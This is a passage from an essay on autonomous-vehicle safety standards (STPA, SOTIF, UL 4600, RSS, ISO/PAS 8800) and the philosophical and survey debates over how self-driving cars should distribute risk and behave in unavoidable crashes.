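| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
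| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems. Engineers can still run it and look at the results, but they lose most of the ways to check it without running it.

### The limits of testing

When engineers cannot inspect a car's software, it is impractical for them to show that it is safe by driving it a long way, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explained in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked for Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought that year. They assumed that human drivers cause one death per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. A car exactly that dangerous has about a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without killing anyone, so covering that distance without a death proves little.

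Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the required test distance to 30 billion miles. Any change to the driving software could introduce a new fault, so the test would have to start again. The factor of a thousand is a judgement about acceptable risk, which they based on airbag reliability and aviation standards without asking the public.

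Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, looked for ways to keep existing safety methods. They identified obstacles including the absence of a driver to take over, algorithms that can behave differently in the same situation, and software that learns from examples. They proposed splitting the system in two. A complex program would choose what the car should do, and a much simpler monitor would check each choice and override it if it was unsafe. Engineers could then build the monitor to a high ASIL by conventional methods and demand less of the complex program. This works only if "unsafe" can be defined simply enough for the monitor to check, and if the monitor doesn't depend on the same faulty perception as the complex program.

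Koopman and Wagner also suggested deploying cars in stages, starting in easy conditions, and injecting faults during tests. A year later, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), they wrote that the biggest challenge might be combining the safety concerns of all the specialties involved into one design and deployment process.

Simulation lets developers test rare situations cheaply, but the simulator can be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart both in a virtual world and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, they placed a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart. The cart's neural network often classified the panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture, and mistook some of the test equipment for a "fridge". The low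 detection rate and several other faults had not appeared in the virtual tests. The team considered removing "bed" from the network's possible answers, which would help in the laboratory but could cause problems on the road, where mattresses sometimes fall off lorries.

### STPA and braking for a pedestrian

Fault trees and FMEA deal mainly with broken parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work as its designers intended. An analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation and then asks why the system might give them. The command to brake for a pedestrian can illustrate the method's four steps.

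The analyst first lists the losses that the people responsible for the system want to prevent. Here, these could be death or injury to a pedestrian or to someone in this car or another one. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the car getting too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, or slowing down more sharply than the vehicle behind it can.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The planning software sends a command to the brake controller, which operates the brakes. Cameras and other sensors send back data, which the perception software uses to track what is on the road. The diagram can also include a remote operator, the managers who approve a software release and the regulator.

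The analyst then considers four ways in which the braking command could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The planner does not brake although a pedestrian is stepping into the road |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The planner brakes hard for a shadow while a lorry is close behind |
| The command comes too early or too late | The planner brakes when the car can no longer stop in time |
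| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The planner releases the brakes when a lamp post briefly hides the pedestrian |

Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios. The planner might fail to brake because the cameras cannot detect a person in dark clothes at night. The perception software might keep reclassifying the object, so that the planner never predicts the object's path, as happened before the Tempe crash. The developers might have programmed the car to ignore uncertain detections because passengers disliked false alarms. A wire might also have come loose, which is the only conventional component failure among these scenarios. For each scenario, the engineers write a design constraint, such as a rule that the car must slow down for any object in its path that it cannot identify.

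The table contains a moral trade-off. If the car brakes whenever there is a 5% chance that an object is a pedestrian, it will rarely fail to brake for a person, but it will often brake for nothing, and a lorry may hit it from behind. Waiting until it is 95% sure makes the passengers safer and pedestrians less safe. STPA identifies both dangers, which a hazard analysis limited to malfunctions might not. It has no rule for weighing them, so the engineer who sets the threshold decides how much risk each group bears.

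### SOTIF and unknown scenarios

ISO responded with a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers harm that occurs without any component failing, because the sensors or algorithms are not good enough or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. One example is a working camera that is blinded by low sun.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

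| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera at a crossing |
| Unknown | A situation that nobody has tested but the car would handle | A person carrying a large mirror confuses the sensors, and nobody has thought of it |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe group by improving the car or restricting its use. They might add a radar, or keep the car off east-facing streets at sunrise. To reduce the unknown unsafe group, they have to find its members through analysis, simulation and driving. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), this process continues until the remaining risk is acceptable.

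Engineers can't count scenarios they haven't thought of, so they have to judge the remaining risk from how often testing still reveals new ones. They also have to decide when to stop testing, and ISO requires a criterion for this but lets the manufacturer choose it. As with ISO 26262, a moral decision about acceptable risk becomes an input to a technical procedure.

The search also raises the question of who should face the unknown dangers while engineers look for them. If a company finds the last few on public roads, it exposes people to danger who never agreed to take part in a test. Bloomfield and colleagues did call this an ethical matter, writing that relying only on real-world trials is generally not considered ethical or responsible, at least without reasonable assurance of safety beforehand.

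Salay and Czarnecki note that SOTIF deals with limitations at the level of the whole vehicle and, unlike ISO 26262, gives programmers no guidance on how to build the software. Mohseni and colleagues add that it treats a trained network as a black box and calls for better performance, which is difficult to achieve. A monitor cannot rely on low reported confidence alone to catch a network's mistakes, because networks often make mistakes with high confidence.

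### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a standard for autonomous products. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case. In a request for comments on vehicle regulation, NHTSA (2020) described the elements of a safety case as goals, arguments and evidence.

For example, a taxi company might set the goal that its cars avoid hitting pedestrians in one district of a city. It argues that the cars detect pedestrians at 60 metres in all operating conditions, can stop within 40 metres at top speed and have a second braking system. The evidence includes detection tests, measured stopping distances and a failure analysis of the brakes. An assessor then looks for gaps. If the company has not tested detection in heavy rain, it has to run those tests, keep the cars off the road in heavy rain or explain why rain makes no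 difference.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but mainly as a record that the engineers followed the required steps with enough rigour. UL 4600 lets a company choose its own methods, including machine learning, but requires it to show that they work. This partly answers the old complaint that integrity levels measure effort rather than safety. However, the company that wants to sell the car writes the safety case, and its argument can be persuasive but wrong.

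UL's standard sets no pass mark for safety, and its scope excludes acceptable levels of risk and the ethical aspects of how a product behaves. A company can therefore make a sound argument that its product meets a goal the public would reject. This is a clear case of division of labour, the first of the four possible explanations for the split, because the drafters knew about the ethical questions and left them to others.

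### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye pointed out that no standard covered a car's driving decisions. They tried to define safe driving with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that a monitor can check while the car is driving.

They did not aim for a car that never crashes. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay parked. They aimed instead for a car that never *causes* a crash, and they took the idea of cause from the legal duty to exercise "reasonable care". RSS has five rules:

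- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

The rule about the car in front becomes a formula for the minimum safe distance:

d = rt + ½at² + (r + at)²/2b − f²/2B

Here *r* is the speed of the rear car and *f* is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond and may be accelerating at a rate *a* until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

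Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). For illustration, let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 m/s², the rear car's braking 5 m/s² and the front car's braking 8 m/s². The rear car needs 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 = 111.35 metres to stop, and the front car needs 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 55 metres. It changes considerably with the assumptions:

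| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 55 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 123 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 111 m |

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives two seconds as the common-sense response time for a human driver and describes its values as "only suggestions". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values because these determine what one driver may assume about another. A cautious value for the front car's braking makes collisions less likely but spreads traffic out.

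These assumptions also determine who is to blame. If the rear car keeps its 55-metre gap and the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, the rear car may hit the front car even though it responded exactly as RSS requires. Under RSS, every car has to respect the same braking limit, so the driver in front is responsible for braking too hard.

RSS makes similar assumptions about pedestrians. If someone steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, and it need not slow down beforehand in case this happens. It also need not allow for a child hidden behind a parked car suddenly running into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that traffic would otherwise come to a standstill. They have a point, but how far a driver should allow for a child's mistakes is a long-standing ethical question, and the answer in RSS is a limit on the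 assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian.

The rule about avoiding crashes settles the case of the bus on the bridge. The car must brake, and it must steer around the bus if it can do so without a collision, assuming the bus stays on its present course. It need not drive off the bridge, since that would be another crash. If the bus is still drifting across, the car brakes in its lane and the bus hits it head-on at a lower speed, and the bus is responsible. RSS does not compare the injuries in each option, as a utilitarian would. It also does not permit the car to scrape the vehicle in the next lane to miss a child.

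The mathematics of RSS has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 study, used a computer theorem prover to show that the rules prevent collisions between two cars when one is following the other. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a gap in the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a joint project with Intel. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen before then. If the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² and the front car at only 5, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The corrected version gives about two metres, because the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to slow down. The original proof relied on the assumption that the front car brakes harder.

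Koopman and colleagues were more concerned about the inputs, because the condition of the other car's brakes is unknown and the slipperiness of the road is not known exactly. A car designed to always allow for an icy hill would leave such large gaps that nobody would want to use it. They proposed dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits and proof of safety. Each proof then holds only if the car has identified its conditions correctly, which again depends on perception.

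A few researchers did recognise the moral content of RSS. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts, and restates the rules in a logic of obligation and permission. Machine ethicists had discussed such logics at their 2005 symposium. Mobileye had arrived at similar ideas through tort law, and had a commercial interest in defining clearly when its cars were not to blame. Liability thus gave one manufacturer a reason to write down and publish moral rules, which complicates the idea that it kept manufacturers away from ethics.

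### The standards in 2026

Most of these responses are now established standards. ISO released SOTIF in 2019 as a preliminary specification, mainly for driver assistance, and in 2022 as a full standard covering all levels of automation. UL revised UL 4600 in 2022 and 2023.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard and is initially valid for three years, here until the end of 2027. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and SOTIF to trained components, on the premise that such components will make some errors. Under it, developers should set requirements for their data, analyse how wrong outputs could cause harm, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system once it is on the road. This covers much of what Salay and colleagues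 had asked for seven years earlier. The third edition of ISO 26262 has not yet been published.

RSS influenced IEEE 2846, although it did not become a standard in its original form. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer, chaired the IEEE 2846 working group. Published in 2022, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to make, including how hard the car in front might brake. It does not prescribe values for these assumptions, so a developer or regulator still has to choose between 55 metres and 66.

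## Philosophical arguments about how a car should crash

ISO 26262 does not cover what a working car should do when it is about to hit something, and UL 4600 leaves the ethics of a product's behaviour to others. Goodall, who took up the question in 2014, knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. Goodall argued that even a perfect autonomous vehicle will sometimes crash, that some of its choices before a crash will be moral ones, and that there is no obvious way to express human morals in software.

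### Why a perfect car would still crash

A passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded articulated lorry needs eight. Goodall pointed out that to be completely safe, a car would have to predict what everybody around it will do for that long, which is impossible on a busy road. Roboticists call a situation an *inevitable collision state* when every move open to a machine ends in a collision. A car waiting at a red light with traffic on all sides is in such a state when a distracted lorry driver comes up behind it too fast to stop, and better sensors would only let the car detect the lorry sooner.

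A car cautious enough to avoid every situation that might turn into one of these would be of little use. In the early 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary drivers and found that a manoeuvre called the flying pass often looked the same as a near-crash in the sensor data. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm. A car that took evasive action every time would do so many times a day, which would itself be dangerous. Designers therefore have to rely on predictions of what other road users will do, which are sometimes wrong. Taking human drivers off the road would not solve this. In 2000, the United States had 256,000 crashes involving wildlife, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists.

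Goodall assumed near-perfect sensors and software to forestall the reply that better engineering would make the ethics unnecessary. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) likewise set aside software errors, poor maintenance and hacking to concentrate on the choices that would remain. ISO 26262 draws the opposite boundary, covering faults rather than the choices of a working car. Neither approach covers a car that has no fault but perceives poorly what is in front of it, which SOTIF addresses. Thought experiments that assume the car sees all the victims clearly do not help with this problem.

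### Scoring the options on the bridge

A car that has to choose how to crash needs some way to compare its options. Goodall suggested a "primitive" formula for the expected severity of a path:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

Here *X* is a path the car could take, *x* is one of its possible outcomes, *s(x)* is the severity of that outcome, and *P(x|X)* is its probability if the car takes that path. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the path with the lowest total.

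Goodall gave no numbers for the bus on the bridge, so the ones below are invented. Higher scores mean worse harm.

| Path | Outcome | Probability | Harm in the car | Harm on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve off the bridge | Severe crash | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash | 100% | 40 | 20 |
| Squeeze past the bus | Severe corner-to-corner crash | 90% | 70 | 30 |
| | No crash | 10% | 0 | 0 |

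If all harm counts equally, the totals are 80 for leaving the bridge, 60 for the head-on crash and 90 for squeezing past, so the car hits the bus. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Off the bridge | Head-on | Squeeze past | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm counts equally | 80 | 60 | 90 | Head-on |
| Harm on the bus counts three times as much | 80 | 100 | 144 | Off the bridge |
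| Only harm in the car counts | 80 | 40 | 63 | Head-on |
| All harm counts equally, but the bus has a 50% chance of swinging back | 80 | 60 | 50 | Squeeze past |

With equal weights, the car should try to squeeze past if the bus has more than a 40% chance of swinging back. Better sensors and better models of drivers could improve the estimate of that chance, but a designer would still have to choose how much weight to give harm on the bus. If that weight is more than two, the car should leave the bridge. A designer might choose a high weight because the bus is full of children, or a low one because the car's owner is the customer. Goodall described the probabilities as the most technically complex part of the formula and the severity function as the most morally difficult.

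The table also shows how hard it would be to check whose safety a manufacturer had prioritized. A car that treats everyone equally and a car that protects only its own occupants both hit the bus head-on, so an investigator could not tell from this crash which rule the car followed. Goodall worried that a carmaker could hide a preference for its customers inside a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

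### Rules and learned morals

Goodall also considered giving the car fixed rules, using Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. A computer that applied this law literally might not brake hard before a collision, because braking can cause whiplash, or might not leave the driveway. Programmers could add exceptions, but new situations would keep coming up.

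A car could instead learn morals from examples, as translation software learned languages after hand-written rules had worked poorly. But people do not always drive as they think they should. A driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to escape a crash, and a network trained on such behaviour would copy it. The network would also be unable to explain its decisions.

Goodall proposed combining the two in three phases. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would first agree on basic rules, such as that injury is preferable to death and that vulnerable road users come first. If the rules conflicted or did not apply, the car would brake and evade. Later, a network trained on crashes and near-crashes that people had scored without time pressure would handle the cases that the rules did not cover. Finally, other software would translate the network's decisions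 into ordinary language. This plan would have required the two communities to work together from the start. It also depended on the kind of software that safety engineers found hardest to verify, although Goodall wanted the basic rules to keep limiting what the network could do.

### The motorcyclist's helmet

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit that one. For the same reason, if it must hit one of two cars, it will hit the one with the better safety rating.

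Goodall objected that programming a car to hit the better-protected person is unfair, because it targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. Lin added that it creates bad incentives, since riders might stop wearing helmets and buyers might avoid brands known for safety, such as Volvo.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good or harm they do, can answer the objection about incentives by considering the whole policy and rejecting it too, since deaths would rise if enough riders gave up their helmets. The objection about fairness is harder to answer because it does not depend on how riders react. Even if nobody changed their behaviour, the policy would shift the risk of death from other riders to those wearing helmets, and the total harm does not reflect who bears it.

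One response is to make the car ignore helmets, but someone must then decide what else it should ignore. Goodall cited American crash data in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a similar collision, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of the same age. A car that used these figures would steer away from old women and towards young men. It would save lives on average, but Goodall expected many people to find it disturbing.

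### Crash optimisation as targeting

Lin called the attempt to choose the least harmful crash "crash-optimization" and compared it to a targeting algorithm, since it picks out some kinds of people or vehicles to hit. He also argued that a programmer may deserve more blame than a driver who does the same thing, because the driver swerves in panic, with a fraction of a second to react and no plan, while the programmer decides a year or more in advance. If the programmer's decision kills someone, a court might treat it as premeditated homicide or, if the programmer had not thought of the possibility, as gross negligence.

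In one of Lin's examples, you are alone in your autonomous car on a narrow cliff road when a school bus with 28 children appears partly in your lane. If you, the children and the bus driver each have a one in three chance of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would kill only you. By this measure, colliding is better only if each person's chance of dying is below one in 30. If the other vehicle is a car with five people in it, the threshold is one in six. Lin objected less to the arithmetic than to the lack of consent. It may be noble to choose to sacrifice yourself for a busload of children, but that is different from your car sacrificing you when nobody told you that it could.

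Another example is closer to engineering. A car is waiting while children cross in front of it, and its software detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The car dodges to the right, as programmed, and the truck drives into the children. Almost everyone would accept whiplash to save the children, so this is hardly a dilemma. The philosopher had described a dangerous flaw in a reasonable-looking function, which is also what safety engineers look for. An analyst using STPA might find it by asking when the command to dodge would be unsafe.

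Lin also described a car that takes control from an inattentive driver who is about to run over five people, then swerves and kills one. The manufacturer is responsible for that death, whereas the driver would have been responsible for five. This gives a company a legal reason to leave out such a function, which supports the idea that liability kept manufacturers away from ethics. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, warning that a company that ignored ethics could face a powerful negligence claim.

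### Replies to the sceptics

In the book chapter, Goodall responded to nine arguments that research on the ethics of crashing was unnecessary. Goodall thought perhaps the strongest was that if autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, research that delays them could lead to more deaths. Goodall replied that the safety benefits were still speculative, that the public does not judge risks by the number of deaths alone, and that total deaths could fall while outcomes worsened for some group, such as cyclists. These are good reasons to examine how the cars distribute risk, but they do not establish how long a delay would be justified, which depends on how much safer the cars turn out to be.

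Many engineers thought that the dilemmas were too rare to matter. The Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes a Google engineer who said that the company's cars had never had to choose between "the baby stroller or the grandmother". It replies that even one dilemma in 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year worldwide, an argument from scale like the earlier fleet calculation for the bus. But nobody in this debate had measured the real rate. Goodall gave a better answer, which did not depend on the rate. Drivers routinely take on some risk to reduce someone else's, for example by crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

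Goodall also argued that a car can still face an ethical problem when somebody else is at fault, because it should protect that person too. Three years later, Mobileye nevertheless built RSS largely around fault.

Goodall borrowed an example from Lin to show a problem with having cars simply obey the law. If a branch is blocking the lane and nobody is coming the other way, a sensible driver crosses the double yellow line to get around it, but a car that strictly follows the law waits for someone to remove the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can't identify its surroundings with complete certainty.

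### Is it a trolley problem?

Lin described the trolley problem as a thought experiment that "may now occur in the real world", and many journalists made the same comparison. Some people in the field soon had misgivings. One of them had used a version of the case in 2012 to argue that engineers should not presume to know the one right answer, but wrote in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that discussion of the trolley problem had got out of hand.

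The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made the first detailed case against the analogy. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, agreed with Goodall and Lin that somebody must decide how cars should crash, but found three differences from the trolley problem:

- The person at the switch decides alone, on the spot and from a few given facts. Carmakers, regulators, lawyers and citizens would decide together, years in advance, and could consider anything relevant.
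- Trolley cases leave out who is legally and morally responsible, which matters a great deal after a real crash.
- The person at the switch knows what will happen, whereas a car has only probabilities.

They illustrated the last difference with a lorry that veers towards a car carrying five passengers. The car could save them by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Unlike in a trolley case, the outcomes are uncertain, because they depend on how heavy the lorry is, whether its driver will steer back or brake, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts and whether the man will jump aside. Many people would object to swerving if it was certain to kill him, but many of them might approve if the chance was 1%. Trolley cases do not help to decide how high a chance is acceptable.

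Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, thought philosophers could fix some of the flaws in their thought experiments. A thought experiment can include a switch that works only 80% of the time, or state who will be liable. It is harder to account for the difference between making one choice and designing for many.

### In control but unable to stop

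In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made an argument about trolley cases that does not depend on their being rare. Such a case requires a car that cannot avoid a collision but has enough control to choose its victim, and these two requirements may conflict. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose. If they are working and the car is moving slowly, it may have time to choose, but the harms are no longer equal, because hitting a wall would only injure the passenger while hitting a pedestrian could be fatal. If the car is moving fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it may be going too fast to steer out of the way.

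Some simple physics suggests that this depends on the speed. Suppose a car on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and has to move two metres to the side to miss a person. Leaving out reaction time, it needs these distances:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve two metres |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |

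In slow city traffic, a car with room to swerve also has room to stop, which supports Himmelreich's argument. On a fast road, a car that detects someone 35 metres ahead cannot stop but can still swerve, and at that speed it could well kill whoever it hits instead. Goodall had already noted that at highway speeds it is often better to combine braking with swerving. Himmelreich's argument is a good reason to doubt many of the dilemmas set in towns, but it does not rule out dilemmas on fast roads. He presented it only as a worry, because the answer depends on engineering facts that a philosopher could not settle.

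He suggested paying more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or turning left at a junction. Designers have to specify exactly how a car behaves in these situations, and a fleet will repeat that behaviour millions of times.

### Designing for every situation at once

Basl and Behrends imagined two programmers arguing about training data. One wants to devote half of it to unavoidable crashes, because getting those right is so important. The other wants to leave them out, because they are rare and the car will learn ordinary driving better without them.

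Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a fleet faces ten dilemmas a year, in each of which the car can kill either one person or five:

| Training data | Deaths in dilemmas | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Half ordinary driving, half dilemmas | 10 | 150 | 160 |

If the programmers want to save as many lives as possible, they should choose the car that kills the five. They still accept that five deaths are worse than one, but they apply this to the decision they face, which is how to train the car for everything it will meet. Safety engineers think in a similar way when they allocate effort across hazards, although the programmers still need a moral principle to decide what to minimise.

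### Who should decide

Himmelreich also thought that trolley cases invite the wrong sort of answer, because they ask what an individual ought to do, while people who disagree about morality have to share the roads and so need a political compromise. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, lists JafariNaimi among the main participants in the dispute. JafariNaimi had a more basic objection, given in the title of a 2018 article, that self-driving cars must not be programmed to kill. Even without a rule for whom to hit, a car that cannot stop will still do something, so the objection works better against programming a choice of victim than against planning for crashes.

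### In defence of trolley cases

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replied to these critics by separating two uses of trolley cases. Some philosophers had written algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return a permissible action. Derek Leben's, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling conceded that such algorithms fail, because a car may not know how many people are involved, let alone how likely each is to survive, and because explicit rules of this kind do not fit the way engineers build the software.

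Keeling defended using trolley cases to find out which facts matter morally. The cases can serve this purpose even if they never happen, just as the ideal gas law helps explain how pressure and temperature affect real gases even though no gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thought that braking would be permissible, which suggests that the difference between killing people and letting them die also matters. Engineers could take this difference into account when designing the car, without a list of the correct response to each crash.

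Keeling answered the objection about probabilities in a similar way. To maximise expected utility, a car multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, as in Goodall's formula. Trolley cases help to determine those values, which are needed whether or not the outcomes are certain. On Himmelreich's political point, Keeling observed that the public accepts laws against murder and theft even though they rest partly on moral arguments.

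Björn Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, was not convinced by Keeling's defence on probabilities. He drew on Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can sometimes override. If so, putting someone in danger can wrong them even if no harm results. Keeling could count exposure to risk among the outcomes that a car evaluates, since his paper defines outcomes very broadly. But a case in which everyone knows who will die cannot show how bad it is to expose a person to a 1% risk. Keeling's defence therefore works for questions such as whether killing is worse than letting die, and much less well for the decisions that a car makes every minute.

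### Ethics as the distribution of risk

Goodall had always treated the subject as broader than dilemmas. The 2014 chapter defines a car's ethical decisions as how much risk to accept and how to divide it among the people affected, and applies this definition to taking a curve or overtaking a cyclist. By 2016, Goodall was recommending risk management over the trolley problem as a framework, as Himmelreich acknowledges.

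One of Goodall's examples from that year is a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on one side and a small car on the other. Moving slightly towards the small car reduces the expected harm, because a collision with the lorry would be worse. Nobody is in immediate danger, and the car has many other options. But if a whole fleet does this over millions of miles, drivers of small cars will have slightly more crashes. They have not agreed to this, and they may be poorer than average.

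An engineer could analyse this example with familiar tools, because it consists of probabilities, severities and a choice of lane position. It raises the same question of fairness as the helmet example, without the improbable set-up. Machine ethics therefore had a framing that suited engineers while most of the attention was on trolley problems. This counts against the view that the two groups were simply asking different questions.

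Lundgren went further and argued that safety requirements were more urgent than the ethics of crashing. A philosopher himself, he complained that his field had widely assumed autonomous vehicles would be very safe, and had spent little time on how safe they should have to be or how to measure it. He also warned against judging a car's decisions in isolation from the road system. A roundabout, for example, typically has more crashes than a junction, but they are mostly minor. Lundgren's article came out in the same month as UL 4600, whose drafters had left others to decide how much risk was acceptable.

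### The debate in the 2020s

Some later philosophers proposed a simpler rule for crashes. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argued that a car should swerve to avoid someone in its path only if it can do so without imposing risks on others. He thought that even people who would divert the trolley should accept this.

Philosophers still debate trolley cases. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair have two fictional professors discuss them, one a strict moral theorist and the other more interested in surveys. They conclude that a car may turn towards a smaller group to save a larger one, but that nobody may be used as a means to save others. For example, a small car with a passenger inside may not drive into the path of an empty car whose brakes have failed, even to stop it from hitting five pedestrians. A functional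 safety engineer would see the brake failure as the problem to solve.

Paulo and Kirchmair want regulators to combine moral theory with public opinion and to use human rights as a tie-breaker. They find both theory and opinion divided on whether to favour the young, for instance, so they apply the right to equal treatment and conclude that the car should ignore age.

*Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of the book written at Hamburg University of Technology, adds a missing character, an engineer called Technico. The book names engineers among the experts who should be involved but includes no engineer's perspective. Technico points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or always count the people in a group. Hölzer also found that the book appears to reverse a survey result that it uses to support its claim that most people want to save the greater number.

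Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default. A car that swerves, especially if it leaves the road, may lose grip, roll over or hit someone it has not detected. Unless the car can estimate those dangers reliably, there is no good reason to expect swerving to reduce harm. Hölzer notes in a footnote that such an estimate requires controllability and severity, which are also two of the three factors that determine an ASIL.

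Lawlor and Hölzer thus end up close to RSS. Their rule is easy to specify and requires little of the car's perception. It still involves a moral choice, because whoever is already in the car's path stays in danger, even if a small risk to someone else would probably save them. As Lin had pointed out, braking can also be the wrong response on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. Even a default of braking therefore needs exceptions, and somebody has to decide how much risk justifies one.

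## Surveys of whom the car should save

The philosophers who argued about how a car should crash relied largely on their own intuitions. From 2015, psychologists and computer scientists asked the public instead, first in small paid surveys and then in an online game that millions of people played. Their work popularized the framing of crashes as moral dilemmas. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) cites a review in which more than half of 238 articles on the ethics of autonomous vehicles mention the trolley case.

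### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* the following year, reported six surveys. The participants were 1,928 Americans who each earned 25 cents on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger or to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% chose to sacrifice the passenger |
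| 2 | 451 | The same, with between one and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member on board, how likely would you be to buy each type of car? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
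| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person would prefer to ride in one that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, as when they require vaccinations for schoolchildren. But a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might backfire. If it put people off buying autonomous vehicles, the delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

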